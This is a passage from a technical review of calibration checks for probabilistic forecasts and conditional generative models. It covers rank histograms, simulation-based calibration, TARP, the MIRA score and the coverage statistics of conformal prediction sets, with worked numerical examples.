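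Comparing means is easier to interpret, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers forecast US growth, inflation and interest rates with a model whose parameters stay constant over time. Its forecasts were overconfident before the mid-1980s and mostly underconfident afterwards. The rank version of the test rejected the model's calibration at every forecast horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2%, while the mean version did not reject it at any horizon.

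They also forecast the joint returns of ten stock indexes on 2,496 days. When the samples kept the dependence seen in past returns, neither energy-score test rejected the joint forecast. When they combined the same single-index forecasts in random order, both tests rejected the joint forecast with p-values below 0.1%.

### Wind speeds over Europe

Allen and colleagues applied their simple summaries to five-day-ahead wind forecasts for central Europe, using the same 1,056 grid points and 1,045 dates as before. Each forecast had 11 members from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They checked the forecasts against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model.

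They compared the raw ensemble with two corrected versions. Both versions used 15 earlier years of data to correct the distribution at each grid point, then took 11 evenly spaced quantiles from it. This step loses the link between neighbouring points, which the two methods restore differently. Ensemble copula coupling copies the rank order of the raw members, so if member 3 had the strongest raw wind at a point, it gets the highest corrected value there. The Schaake shuffle instead copies the rank order of 11 past observed maps. Both methods give the same set of values at each point, so their single-point histograms are identical.

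The raw ensemble was slightly too narrow at single points. The correction fixed this and made the band-depth histogram much flatter. All three sets of forecasts did well on the variance of wind speed across the map and on the share of the map with winds above 6 metres per second.

The dependence pre-rank, by contrast, showed that the raw forecasts severely underestimated how similar the wind is at adjacent points. Ensemble copula coupling did not correct this, as expected, because it copies the raw rank order. The Schaake shuffle reduced the error but did not remove it. E-value tests rejected calibration for all three forecasts on dependence, for only the raw forecast on band depth, and for none on scale.

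Another pre-rank measured whether the wind varies equally in all directions. By this measure, the raw forecasts and those from ensemble copula coupling varied too evenly. No other pre-rank had detected direction errors in the simulations.

Some of the histograms were nearly redundant. For the raw forecasts, the outcome's rank by location had a correlation of 0.95 with its average rank. Band depth's correlations with the other pre-ranks were all between -0.1 and 0.1, so it added more information.

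### One powerful test or several readable histograms?

Knüppel and colleagues argue for a single summary that is sensitive to as many errors as possible, because forecasters often publish for a broad audience and don't know which features will matter to each user. A single test also avoids the need to correct for multiple testing.

Allen and colleagues think the main purpose of a rank histogram is to show what is wrong with a forecast. A pre-rank that responds to every kind of error gives similar histograms for different errors, so a forecaster learns that the model has failed but not what to fix. They prefer several simple pre-ranks that each measure a different property. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also recommend using several, because each method they compared can miss an error that another detects.

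The disagreement is mostly about what the check is for. Allen and colleagues accept that readability may matter less in a formal test, and the score-based tests come with plots that show when a forecast was too confident. An evaluator who must accept or reject a forecast has good reason to choose one score-based rank test in advance. If the test rejects the forecast, histograms for single coordinates and then for location, scale and dependence can help locate the error. With only a few coordinates, the simulations give much less reason to prefer the score-based tests.

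If the user's purpose is known, the quantity they need is a good pre-rank. A health ministry that plans for national case numbers can rank the observed total among the totals of the simulated maps. In the Japanese study, this would have tested the forecast of the national total, which failed. The prefecture histograms tested only the prefecture forecasts, which were nearly right.

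## Can samples alone show that a generative model's whole distribution is right?

Some predictions run from data back to their cause. An astronomer may have a distorted image of a distant galaxy and want to know what the galaxy looks like without the distortion. Write θ for the hidden quantity and y for the data. Many values of θ could have produced the same y, so the answer is a probability distribution for θ given y, called the posterior. The distribution of θ before anyone sees the data is the prior. A conditional generative model takes y as input and produces a cloud of samples of θ. (Here θ is the outcome to predict, and y has the role that the features x had earlier.)

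To check the posterior for one y directly, an evaluator would need many true values of θ that all produced that y. A simulator can generate any number of pairs by drawing θ from the prior and then simulating y. But it practically never produces the same y twice, so each y comes with a single true θ. The evaluator therefore has to pool cases with different y, and errors at different y can cancel.

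A small example shows which checks this affects. Suppose θ follows N(0,1), and the measurement y is θ plus independent noise from N(0,1). The correct posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), centred halfway between the prior mean and y. One wrong model always returns the prior, N(0,1), whatever the value of y. Another returns N(y,1), which would be correct if all values of θ had been equally plausible beforehand.

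### Simulation-based calibration

One simulated case proves as little about a posterior as one day does about a weather forecast. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore propose simulation-based calibration, which repeats four steps many times:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate data y from θ*.
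3. Draw L samples of θ from the model's posterior for y.
4. Count the samples below θ*. For a θ with several coordinates, choose a summary f(θ) that gives one number, and count the samples with f(θ) below f(θ*).

The first two steps give the same distribution of pairs as drawing y first and then drawing θ* from the correct posterior for y. If the model is right, θ* and the samples are independent draws from that posterior. By the earlier rank proof, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L, and the evaluator can read the histogram like any other rank histogram.

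Talts and colleagues tried this on several statistical programs. When they simulated a regression slope from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted a model whose prior had standard deviation 1, the histogram was U-shaped. When they checked a fast approximation for mapping HIV prevalence in Kenya with 1,000 simulations, the histogram looked fine, but the cumulative curve showed slightly too many low ranks. The check is slow with conventional methods, mainly because they must fit the model again for every simulated dataset. A trained generative model avoids most of this work because it can produce samples for any y.

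Since the data come from a simulator, the method cannot show whether the simulator resembles the real world. It also misses both wrong models in the example if the evaluator ranks θ itself. For the model that ignores the data, θ* and the samples are all independent draws from the prior, so the ranks are uniform whatever summary f(θ) the evaluator chooses. For the model that ignores the prior, θ* - y is the noise with its sign reversed, so over all cases it follows N(0,1), as the model predicts.

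### Test quantities that also use the data

The model that ignores the data makes opposite errors on positive and negative measurements, and these errors cancel over all cases. When y is positive, θ* tends to be high, and on average two thirds of the samples lie below it. When y is negative, on average one third do.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) shows that the evaluator can prevent this by ranking a quantity f(θ, y) that also depends on the data. In the example, the evaluator could count the samples below θ* when y is positive and those above θ* when y is negative. The share of samples counted averages two thirds for the model that ignores the data and one third for the model that ignores the prior, so this check detects both errors.

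They also prove that for any wrong posterior there is some data-dependent quantity whose ranks are not uniform. One such quantity is the correct posterior density divided by the model's density. Computing it requires knowing the correct posterior, so they recommend the likelihood p(y | θ) as a practical default. In the example, ranking by likelihood means ranking by closeness to y. This detects the error in the model that ignores the data, because the truth has a higher likelihood than 70% of that model's samples on average. But it misses the model that ignores the prior, because the distances of that model's samples from y have the same distribution as the truth's distance from y.

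Modrák and colleagues measured how many simulations the likelihood needs, using a model with two unknown means:

| Error in the program | Simulations needed to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Returns the prior | a handful |
| Ignores one of 3 observations | about 20 |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | discrepancy still small after 1,000 |

In the last case, the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the error fairly quickly, but an evaluator would have to know which observation to suspect. Another program tested got each mean right but left out the correlation between them. The ranks of the two means showed nothing wrong, but the likelihood of all the data was the first quantity to show a serious problem.

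Many scientific simulators can produce data but cannot compute the likelihood of those data. An evaluator then needs a different quantity.

### Coverage of highest-density regions

A highest-density region is the smallest region that holds a given share of a distribution's probability. It contains every θ where the model's density is above some threshold, so the log-score rank test described earlier checks its coverage. If the share of samples with a higher density than the true value θ* is below 1 - alpha, θ* lies in the region with nominal level 1 - alpha.

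This check requires the model's density at θ* and at every sample, though the density need only be known up to a constant for each y. Some networks provide this, including normalising flows, which transform a simple distribution through reversible steps. Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models usually produce only samples.

The model that ignores the data passes this check too. Its 90% region is the same for every y, and it contains 90% of the prior probability. The true values come from the prior, so 90% of them fall in the region.

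Many other wrong models also pass in the example. Over all pairs, θ - wy follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 - 2w + 2w² for any w, so a model that returns N(wy, 1 - 2w + 2w²) has correct highest-density coverage at every level. Setting w = 1/2 gives the correct posterior, w = 0 gives the model that ignores the data, and w = 1 gives the model that ignores the prior.

Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, found a similar family in a problem with eight parameters. They trained a model to minimise its error in highest-density coverage, and training ended at a posterior that was biased and too wide, though neither fault was visible in its coverage error.

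### Counting samples in a ball

Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, replace the density with a distance. Their method, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), works as follows:

1. Take a pair (θ*, y) and draw n samples of θ from the model for y.
2. Choose a reference point r. It may depend on y but must not use θ* in any other way.
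3. Draw a ball around r that just reaches θ*.
4. Record the share of samples inside the ball.
5. Repeat for many pairs and check whether the shares are uniform.

Suppose θ is the position of a light source on a map, and the model returns five samples. The table gives their distances from two possible reference points.

| | Position | Distance from (1, 1) | Distance from (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
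| Truth | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Sample A | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 4.12 |
| Sample B | (3, 3) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Sample C | (1, 4) | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Sample D | (4, 2) | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| Sample E | (2, 2) | 1.41 | 3.16 |

With the reference point (1, 1), the ball has radius 2.24 and contains A and E, so the share is 2/5. With (1, 5), it contains B, C and E, so the share is 3/5. The distance from r is a pre-rank function, like those used for weather maps, so the shares 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1 are equally likely if the model is right.

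If the model's distribution is too narrow, the truth often lies outside the cloud of samples, so the ball tends to contain almost all of the samples or almost none. If the distribution is too wide, the truth tends to lie near the middle of the cloud, so the ball contains about half of the samples too often.

Lemos and colleagues first tested the method on normal posteriors. The shares were uniform for a correct model with up to 1,000 parameters, but not for models that were too narrow or too wide. They also built a model whose error depended on the true value in a way that left highest-density coverage correct. TARP detected this error with every distribution of reference points they tried.

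Their most realistic test used gravitational lensing, in which the gravity of one galaxy distorts the image of another behind it. The model had to recover the undistorted galaxy as 256 pixel values. They chose a normal prior so that they could sample from the exact posterior, and compared those samples with ones from an approximation commonly used with diffusion models. On 500 simulated images, with 1,000 samples for each, the exact samples passed and the approximate ones failed. Because they drew the reference points from the prior, this test could not have detected a model that ignored the image and returned the prior.

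In a separate experiment, the prior was N(0,1), and each dataset had 50 measurements of θ with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so the data almost determined θ. A model that ignored the data and returned the prior passed the highest-density check. It also passed TARP when the reference points were random numbers between 0 and 1, but failed when each reference point was the dataset's first measurement plus a random number from that range.

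### Is TARP necessary and sufficient?

Lemos and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary and sufficient for a correct posterior. It is necessary because a correct model gives uniform shares for any permitted choice of reference points. Whether it is sufficient depends on how the evaluator chooses those points.

The two wrong models show why. The table gives the average share of samples inside the ball for three ways of choosing r. For a correct model, this share is 50%.

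| Reference point | Model ignores the data | Model ignores the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every y | 50% (uniform) | 30% |
| y | 30% | 50% (uniform) |
| Far above y if y is positive, far below y if y is negative | 33% | 67% |

A test with a fixed reference point doesn't detect the model that ignores the data, because the truth and the samples are all draws from the prior, so their distances from that point have the same distribution. Using y as the reference point detects that model but misses the one that ignores the prior. The model that ignores the prior is wrong for nearly every y, but it predicts the distribution of θ - y correctly over all cases, so moving the reference point from y to y + 1, or by any other fixed amount, doesn't help.

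The third choice works because it treats positive and negative measurements differently. When y is positive, the samples from N(y,1) are too high on average, so the truth is further than most samples from a point far above y. When y is negative, the samples are too low on average, but the reference point is now below y, so the truth is again further from it than most samples are, and the two errors add up.

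The theorem behind TARP covers all such choices at once. It assumes that both posterior densities are continuous and that the model gives positive density wherever the true posterior p does. If coverage is correct at every level for every function r(y), the model's density q must equal p. To see why, consider very small balls. Correct coverage means that the ratio

p(r(y) | y) / q(r(y) | y)

averages 1 over y. If we move the reference points only for data in some small region, the average must stay at 1. The ratio therefore cannot depend on where we put the reference point, and since both densities integrate to 1, it must equal 1.

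An evaluator usually draws one random point per case and pools all the shares into one curve. This checks a single average, while the theorem requires correct coverage for every function separately. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that reference points must depend on y to reveal a model that returns the prior, and they leave users to decide whether that is a risk. But the model that ignores the prior shows that dependence on y is not enough.

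Remy and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with two possible datasets, y₀ and y₁, that are equally common. With one set of reference points, balls that should contain the truth half the time contain it 70% of the time for y₀ and 30% for y₁, so pooled coverage looks perfect. With a second set, the figures are 60% and 40%, which also average 50%. But if the evaluator uses the first set for y₀ and the second for y₁, coverage is (70% + 40%)/2 = 55% instead of 50%, which reveals the error.

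They turn this idea into a measure of miscalibration. A rule assigns one reference point to every y. For each rule, let F(u) be the fraction of cases in which the share of samples inside the ball is at most u. The measure is

the average over rules of ∫₀¹ (F(u) - u)² du.

Squaring the gap before averaging over rules keeps errors under different rules from cancelling. Errors at different y can still cancel within a rule, so the rules must vary enough that the errors don't cancel under all of them. Remy and colleagues prove that, if two conditions hold, the measure is zero only for the correct posterior. First, for each y, the reference points must come arbitrarily close to every possible θ. Second, the rules must include those that switch between sets of reference points across any flat boundary in the space of data, as the third rule in the table does at y = 0.

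Samples alone can therefore identify the correct posterior in principle, given unlimited pairs, samples and rules. With a finite test set, an error that affects only a rare kind of data can still go unnoticed.

### The MIRA score

TARP produces a curve, and two curves that leave the diagonal in different ways are hard to rank. Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, propose a single score, whose name stands for "Mass In Random Areas". For each pair (θ*, y), the evaluator picks a random centre and draws one sample from the model to mark the edge of a ball around it. The evaluator then draws N more samples, counts the number n inside the ball, and notes whether the truth is inside too. The score is

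- (n + 1)/(N + 2) if the truth is inside
- (N - n + 1)/(N + 2) if it is outside.

These are the probabilities of the two results under a correct model. Sorting the N samples and the edge sample by distance from the centre leaves N + 2 places where the truth could fall, and n + 1 of them are inside the ball. In the light-source example, if the centre is (1, 1) and the edge is sample E, only A of the other four samples is inside, so n = 1. The truth is outside, so the score is (4 - 1 + 1)/6 = 0.67.

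The final score is the average over many pairs and balls. With many samples, the share p of samples inside is uniform between 0 and 1. Under a correct model the truth is inside with probability p and then scores p, and otherwise it scores 1 - p. The expected score is therefore

∫₀¹ [p² + (1 - p)²] dp = 2/3.

For finite N it is (2N + 3)/(3(N + 2)), which is 0.652 with 20 samples, so an evaluator with few samples should expect a value below 2/3.

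The MIRA score is never below 1/2 on average, and models that are too narrow tend to score below 2/3. A model that is too wide can score above 2/3, up to 3/4, so a higher score isn't always better, and MIRA is not a proper scoring rule.

A model can score 2/3 and still be wrong. In one test by Sharief and colleagues, a model that was too narrow scored about 0.62 and one that was too wide scored about 0.70. A model that was too narrow on about 40% of cases and too wide on the rest would therefore score close to 2/3. Like TARP, the score can also fail to detect a model that returns the prior if the centres are random. In their tests, such a model scored 0.6665 with random centres and 0.54 with centres placed near the data.

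The paper also describes a stricter version, which uses only cases with the truth inside the ball and checks the whole distribution of scores. This version establishes only that the truth's pooled ranks are uniform, although the paper calls it sufficient. A model that returns the prior also satisfies this condition if the centres are chosen without regard to the data.

The score is most useful for comparing models. Sharief and colleagues tested it on three-colour images of lensed galaxies, each 64 × 64 pixels. Their four candidate models combined the right or wrong kind of galaxy with the right or wrong noise level. With only 16 test images and 64 samples per image, the score identified the correct model, while the TARP curves of the other three were hard to rank.

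### Using coverage to train a model

Remy and colleagues also use their measure as a training loss. A small change in the model usually leaves the number of samples inside a ball unchanged, so the count gives no useful gradient for training. They therefore replace it with a smooth function of the distances. Most of their rules start from a rough estimate of θ and shift it in a direction that depends on which side of a random boundary the data fall.

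They fine-tuned diffusion models for three imaging problems: magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), reconstructing an object from scattered waves, and recovering a fluid's state from measurements of it. All the models were strongly overconfident at first, with MIRA scores between 0.51 and 0.61. Fine-tuning with the new loss brought all three scores into the range expected of a correct model. Fine-tuning with the energy score or a pixel-by-pixel version of the continuous ranked probability score did so only on the fluid problem. For wave scattering, the new loss gave a MIRA score of 0.68, compared with 0.53 and 0.57 for the other two.

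The TARP results are less favourable. The average gap between the coverage curve and the diagonal was 0.11 on the fluid problem, compared with 0.17 for the better of the two scoring rules. On wave scattering, it was 0.28 against 0.35. The maximum gap is 0.5, so 0.28 is large, and this model was still far from calibrated despite its MIRA score. On MRI, the energy score gave the smallest gap.

The new loss made the posteriors 15% to 58% wider, with little effect on the accuracy of the average reconstruction. On MRI, however, the improvement depended on the number of sampling steps. Diffusion models generate samples by removing noise in steps, and training used 20. With 100 or 500 steps, which should approximate the model's distribution more closely, the MIRA score fell below that of a model trained without the new loss. Some of what the model learned had apparently compensated for errors of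 the 20-step sampler. A calibration check therefore tests the model together with its sampling settings.

### Tests for particular data

An astronomer usually cares about the posterior for one observed image, y. Each y comes with only one true θ, so a test of the posterior at a particular y has to use data from similar observations.

*Diagnostics for conditional density models and Bayesian inference algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) does this by computing a PIT value for each pair and training a regression model to predict from y whether that value is at most u. If the posterior is right for every y, the predicted probability is u everywhere. In the example, the model that ignores the data has a PIT value of at most 1/2 in half of all cases, but the probability is 8% when y = 2 and 92% when y = -2. The regression therefore shows where the model is wrong and in which direction.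 The same approach can check the coverage of prediction sets.

The local classifier test by Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023) examines the whole posterior. A classifier takes θ and y and estimates the probability that θ is the true value rather than a sample from the model. If the model is right, no classifier can do better than always estimating 1/2. For the model that ignores the data, the best possible classifier at y = 2 estimates 70% for θ = 1 and 4% for θ = -1. The evaluator trains the classifier on many pairs, then applies it to the model's samples for the one y of interest. Training other classifiers on shuffled labels shows how far from 1/2 the estimates would be by chance.

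A classifier that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Sharief and colleagues, who were promoting their own score, MIRA, as an alternative, tested this with 50 parameters. The true posterior had the same mean and variance as the model but heavier tails, and the classifier test did not detect the error. They report that MIRA did, but its score of 0.646 was below 2/3 by less than its uncertainty of 0.025. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such errors are hard to detect more strongly than the claim that MIRA detects them.

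Kernel tests avoid training a classifier. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2021) compares two collections of pairs. One contains each forecast with its true outcome, and the other contains each forecast with an outcome drawn from that forecast. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two pairs are. If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, pairs from different collections are as similar on average as pairs from the same collection. With a suitable kernel, this equality also implies that the forecasts are auto-calibrated.

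These tests group cases by forecast, so they cannot detect the model that ignores the data, which gives the same auto-calibrated forecast every time. They can detect the model that ignores the prior, because when it forecasts N(y, 1), the true values follow N(y/2, 1/2). A test that compared pairs of y and θ would detect both models. With limited data, the choice of kernel determines which errors the test is likely to find.

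### Coverage at one true value

Simulation-based calibration and TARP both average over true values drawn from the prior. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, object that a real experiment has one fixed true value, and that a model can pass these tests while being unreliable at that value. They compared a neural network's posteriors with those from a conventional likelihood calculation on 1,000 simulated universes. The posteriors were for a cosmological parameter that measures how far density variations in the early universe departed from a normal distribution.

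The two methods largely agreed on the posterior means and, on average, the variances. But the network's posteriors were often too wide when it used two data summaries, the power spectrum and the bispectrum, together. They could be wider than with one summary alone, although the network had passed the coverage tests.

Incorrect coverage at one true value of θ does not show that a posterior is wrong. In the example, the 90% interval from the correct posterior N(y/2, 1/2) contains the truth 98% of the time if θ is 0, but only 63% of the time if θ is 2. Its coverage averages 90% over the prior.

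The posteriors that widened with more data are stronger evidence of an error, because extra data cannot increase the average variance of a correct posterior. The network may have failed to use part of the combined data. Modrák and colleagues prove that a program that ignores part of the data but computes the correct posterior given the rest passes every test that doesn't use the ignored part. Its posteriors are calibrated but wider than they need to be. A coverage test can reveal this only if its reference points or test quantities depend on the ignored data.

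## How is the coverage of conformal prediction sets measured?

An evaluator measures coverage by counting how often the sets contain the outcome on test data. For conformal prediction, theory gives the expected average rate and how much the measured rate should vary around it. This lets an evaluator judge whether 88% is a bad result for sets with a nominal level of 90%.

### Split conformal prediction with ten calibration days

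Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. The split version is the easiest to use. It starts from a model that someone has already trained, and has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which says how badly the outcome y fits the model's prediction for the features x. For a temperature forecast, this can be the absolute error.
2. Compute the score for n cases that the model did not see in training. These cases form the calibration set.
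3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 - alpha) rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every outcome whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose the absolute errors on ten calibration days, in °C and sorted, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.1. For 80% sets, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to k = 9, so the threshold is the ninth error, 3.0. If tomorrow's forecast is 15 °C, the set runs from 12 to 18 °C. For 90% sets, k = 10 and the set runs from 10.9 to 19.1 °C. For 95% sets, k would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the set must include every possible temperature. A finite threshold requires n to be at least (1 - alpha)/alpha, which is 9 for 90% sets, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

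The proof of marginal coverage uses the same argument as the rank histogram. Let S be the score of the new case. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the model and the score function were fixed beforehand. Without ties, S is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among these scores. The set contains the outcome exactly when S is at most the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that its rank is at most k. So

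P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1),

and because k is rounded up,

1 - alpha ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 - alpha + 1/(n + 1).

In the example, the 80% sets have coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Using the 8th smallest error, because 8 is 80% of ten, would give coverage of only 8/11, or 73%.

The probability in this guarantee is over the calibration data and the new case together, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model makes large errors on the calibration data, which raise the threshold and widen the sets.

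Other scores suit other models. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to a label. For quantile regression, it can be the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the predicted interval, counted as negative if the outcome is inside.

### Sets built from a cloud

Conformal prediction also works with models that produce only samples, even if those samples are miscalibrated. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance from the outcome to the nearest of M samples as the score. The set for a new case contains every point within the threshold distance of at least one of its M samples, so it consists of M balls of equal size, which may overlap.

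For example, suppose a cold front may or may not arrive, so the samples are 8, 9, 9.5, 17 and 18 °C, and the threshold is 1.2 °C. The set consists of two intervals, 6.8 to 10.7 °C and 15.8 to 19.2 °C. A single interval around the average of 12.3 °C would have to include the unlikely temperatures in between. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) makes the same objection to a single ball around the mean when a distribution has several peaks. Wang and colleagues give the example of a taxi passenger's drop-off point, which may be at any of several popular places that are far apart.

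The proof still holds if every case gets the same number of new samples from the same model. The scores are then exchangeable, and the coverage probability also averages over the random samples. Many of the pre-rank functions described earlier could also serve as scores, such as the average distance from the outcome to the samples. They don't have to treat the outcome and the samples symmetrically, because conformal prediction compares scores only between cases.

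In experiments on artificial data with several peaks, all the methods that Wang and colleagues compared reached the target coverage. The sets from their own method were several times smaller than those from a method that always returns one interval. Drawing more samples per prediction made the sets smaller, but the gains shrank as the number of samples grew, and they settled on 40 samples for single numbers and 1,000 for pairs. They also used the 1 - alpha quantile of the calibration scores without the n + 1 correction. With n calibration cases, this can lower coverage by up to 1/(n + 1), which matters when n is ten but hardly when it is 1,000.

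### The conformal p-value is a rank

Split conformal prediction gives a set for every nominal level, and these sets are nested because raising the level raises the threshold, which can only enlarge the set. The evaluator can therefore record the lowest level at which the set contains the outcome.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 17 °C, an error of 2.0 °C. Seven of the ten calibration errors are smaller and three are larger. The outcome has rank 8 of 11, so it enters the set once k reaches 8, which happens at nominal levels above 7/11, or 64%. The conformal p-value expresses the same information:

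p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S)/(n + 1).

Here p = 4/11, or about 0.36. The set with nominal level 1 - alpha contains the outcome exactly when p is greater than alpha. Without ties, p is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1, so it serves the same purpose as a PIT value. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) reviews this connection and shows that classical rank tests depend on the same property.

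Conformal p-values are uniform for any model if the cases are exchangeable, so their histogram doesn't show whether the model's own forecasts are probabilistically calibrated, as a PIT histogram does. Even a model that predicts 0 °C every day would produce uniform p-values, though its prediction sets would be very large.

A failure that chance can't explain therefore points to a bug or to calibration and test cases that aren't exchangeable. For example, the weather may have changed since calibration, or the calibration cases may have been part of the training data. An evaluator learns very little about the model from a pass. To test the model, the evaluator has to check its predictive distributions or samples before the conformal step.

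The p-values of different test cases are also dependent, because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, nearly all the p-values tend to be low too. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level would reject a correct procedure about 31% of the time. The two-sample version of the test, which compares the test scores with the calibration scores, allows for the chance variation in both.

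### Getting a CDF back

The same method produces a whole predictive distribution if it uses signed errors instead of absolute ones. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* credits this idea, called a conformal predictive system, to Vovk and colleagues.

Suppose the ten errors above, with signs, are -4.1, -1.9, -1.2, -0.8, -0.3, 0.5, 1.1, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.0, where a positive error means that the day was warmer than forecast. Adding them to tomorrow's forecast of 15 °C gives ten temperatures from 10.9 to 18.0 °C. These divide the temperature scale into 11 intervals, and the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of them. Six of the ten temperatures are below 16 °C, so the probability that tomorrow stays below 16 °C is between 6/11 and 7/11. We can choose a value in this range at random, as we do for a PIT with jumps.

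This CDF gives intervals at any level. Its randomised PIT is uniform whenever the cases are exchangeable, so, as with the p-values, uniformity is not evidence that the model is good. In this simple version, the distribution even has the same shape every day and only its position changes.

The paper adapts the method to Gaussian processes, which here interpolate between known values of a function and give a normal distribution everywhere else. On a standard test function with 150 known values, the adapted version improved calibration without making the predictions less accurate. The CDF it produces rises in steps, but some algorithms that choose where to evaluate the function next need a smooth one, so the paper also proposes a smooth alternative that fits a parametric distribution to the errors.

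### Coverage with one calibration set

The coverage guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, but a user normally has only one. Once the threshold is fixed, the actual coverage of the prediction sets may be above or below the nominal level.

If the scores are independent and continuous with CDF F, the coverage for a threshold q is F(q). By the argument for the PIT, the values of F at the n calibration scores are independent and uniform. The coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. For this to be close to u, k - 1 of the numbers must be below u, one must be close to it, and n - k must be above. The density of the coverage is thus proportional to

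uᵏ⁻¹(1 - u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the Beta(k, n + 1 - k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), as the guarantee requires.

Coverage varies widely from one calibration set to another when the sets are small. For the 80% sets based on ten days, coverage has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points and a 15% chance of being below 70%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the example of 90% sets with 30 calibration cases, where coverage is below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

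### Coverage on a finite test set

A finite test set adds more randomness. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of the number of hits by adding the test cases one at a time. The first test case is a hit with probability k/(n + 1). If h of the first j test cases are hits, then k + h of the n + j scores seen so far are at or below the threshold, and the next score is equally likely to take any rank among them. It is therefore a hit with probability

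(k + h)/(n + j + 1).

With ten calibration days and 80% sets, the first test day is a hit with probability 9/11. The second is a hit with probability 10/12 if the first was a hit and 9/12 if it was a miss. Hits make further hits more likely because they are evidence that the shared threshold is high.

The resulting count has a beta-binomial distribution. It is what one would get by drawing the coverage from Beta(k, n + 1 - k) and then tossing a coin with that probability m times, where m is the number of test cases. (Marques's theorems round the second parameter up where the proofs correctly round it down.) With p = k/(n + 1), the variance of the measured coverage is

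p(1 - p)(n + 1 + m)/(m(n + 2)),

or roughly p(1 - p)(1/n + 1/m). The calibration set and the test set contribute equally if they are the same size. For 90% sets, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

| Calibration cases | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | Unlimited test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Suppose an evaluator uses 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases and measures 88% coverage. This is 1.5 standard deviations below the expected 90%. A correct procedure gives 88% or less about 8% of the time, so this result is no reason to suspect a fault. About 95% of the time, a correct procedure gives a result between 87.3% and 92.5%.

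If an evaluator assumes that the threshold gives exactly the target coverage, the significance test will reject about 17% of correct procedures instead of the intended 5%. The evaluator would use the binomial standard deviation, 0.95 points, and conclude that measured coverage of 88% is significantly too low.

Adding test cases can't remove the variation that comes from calibration. If the evaluator measured 88% on a million test cases, the true coverage for this threshold would be very close to 88%. The procedure could still be correct, since about 2% of calibration sets produce a threshold with coverage that low. But this threshold would miss about 12% of the time, so anyone using it may want to recalibrate with more data.

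### How many calibration cases are enough?

Marques uses the beta distribution to calculate the smallest number of calibration cases, n, that keeps coverage close to the nominal level with a chosen probability. For 90% sets, staying within 5 points with 95% probability requires 128 cases. Staying within 1 point requires 3,448, and staying within half a point requires 13,821. Halving the tolerance requires about four times as many cases because the standard deviation of the coverage is roughly proportional to 1/√n. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 cases as a rule of thumb, which typically keeps the coverage of 90% sets between 88% and 92%.

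Users who care only about coverage being too low can ask for a tolerance region, which has at least a stated coverage for a stated share of calibration sets. Statisticians have built such regions from sorted data since the 1940s, as Hulsman (2022) recounts in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. The method is the same as for ordinary conformal sets, but with a higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, taking the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives coverage of at least 90% for about 95% of calibration sets. The prediction sets are somewhat larger, and their average coverage is 91.5%.

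### Keeping the data apart

A sound measurement of coverage needs separate data for each step. The developer fits the model on training data, chooses its settings on validation data, sets the threshold on the calibration set, and measures coverage on the test set.

Measuring coverage on data already used to train the model or calibrate the sets can give a meaningless result. A Gaussian process that passes exactly through its training points has a zero-width interval at each one, containing the known value. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* notes that measured coverage on those points is therefore 100% at every nominal level. Measuring coverage on the calibration set is just as uninformative. With 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, exactly 901 scores are at or below the threshold for 90% sets, so measured coverage is 90.1% whatever the model.

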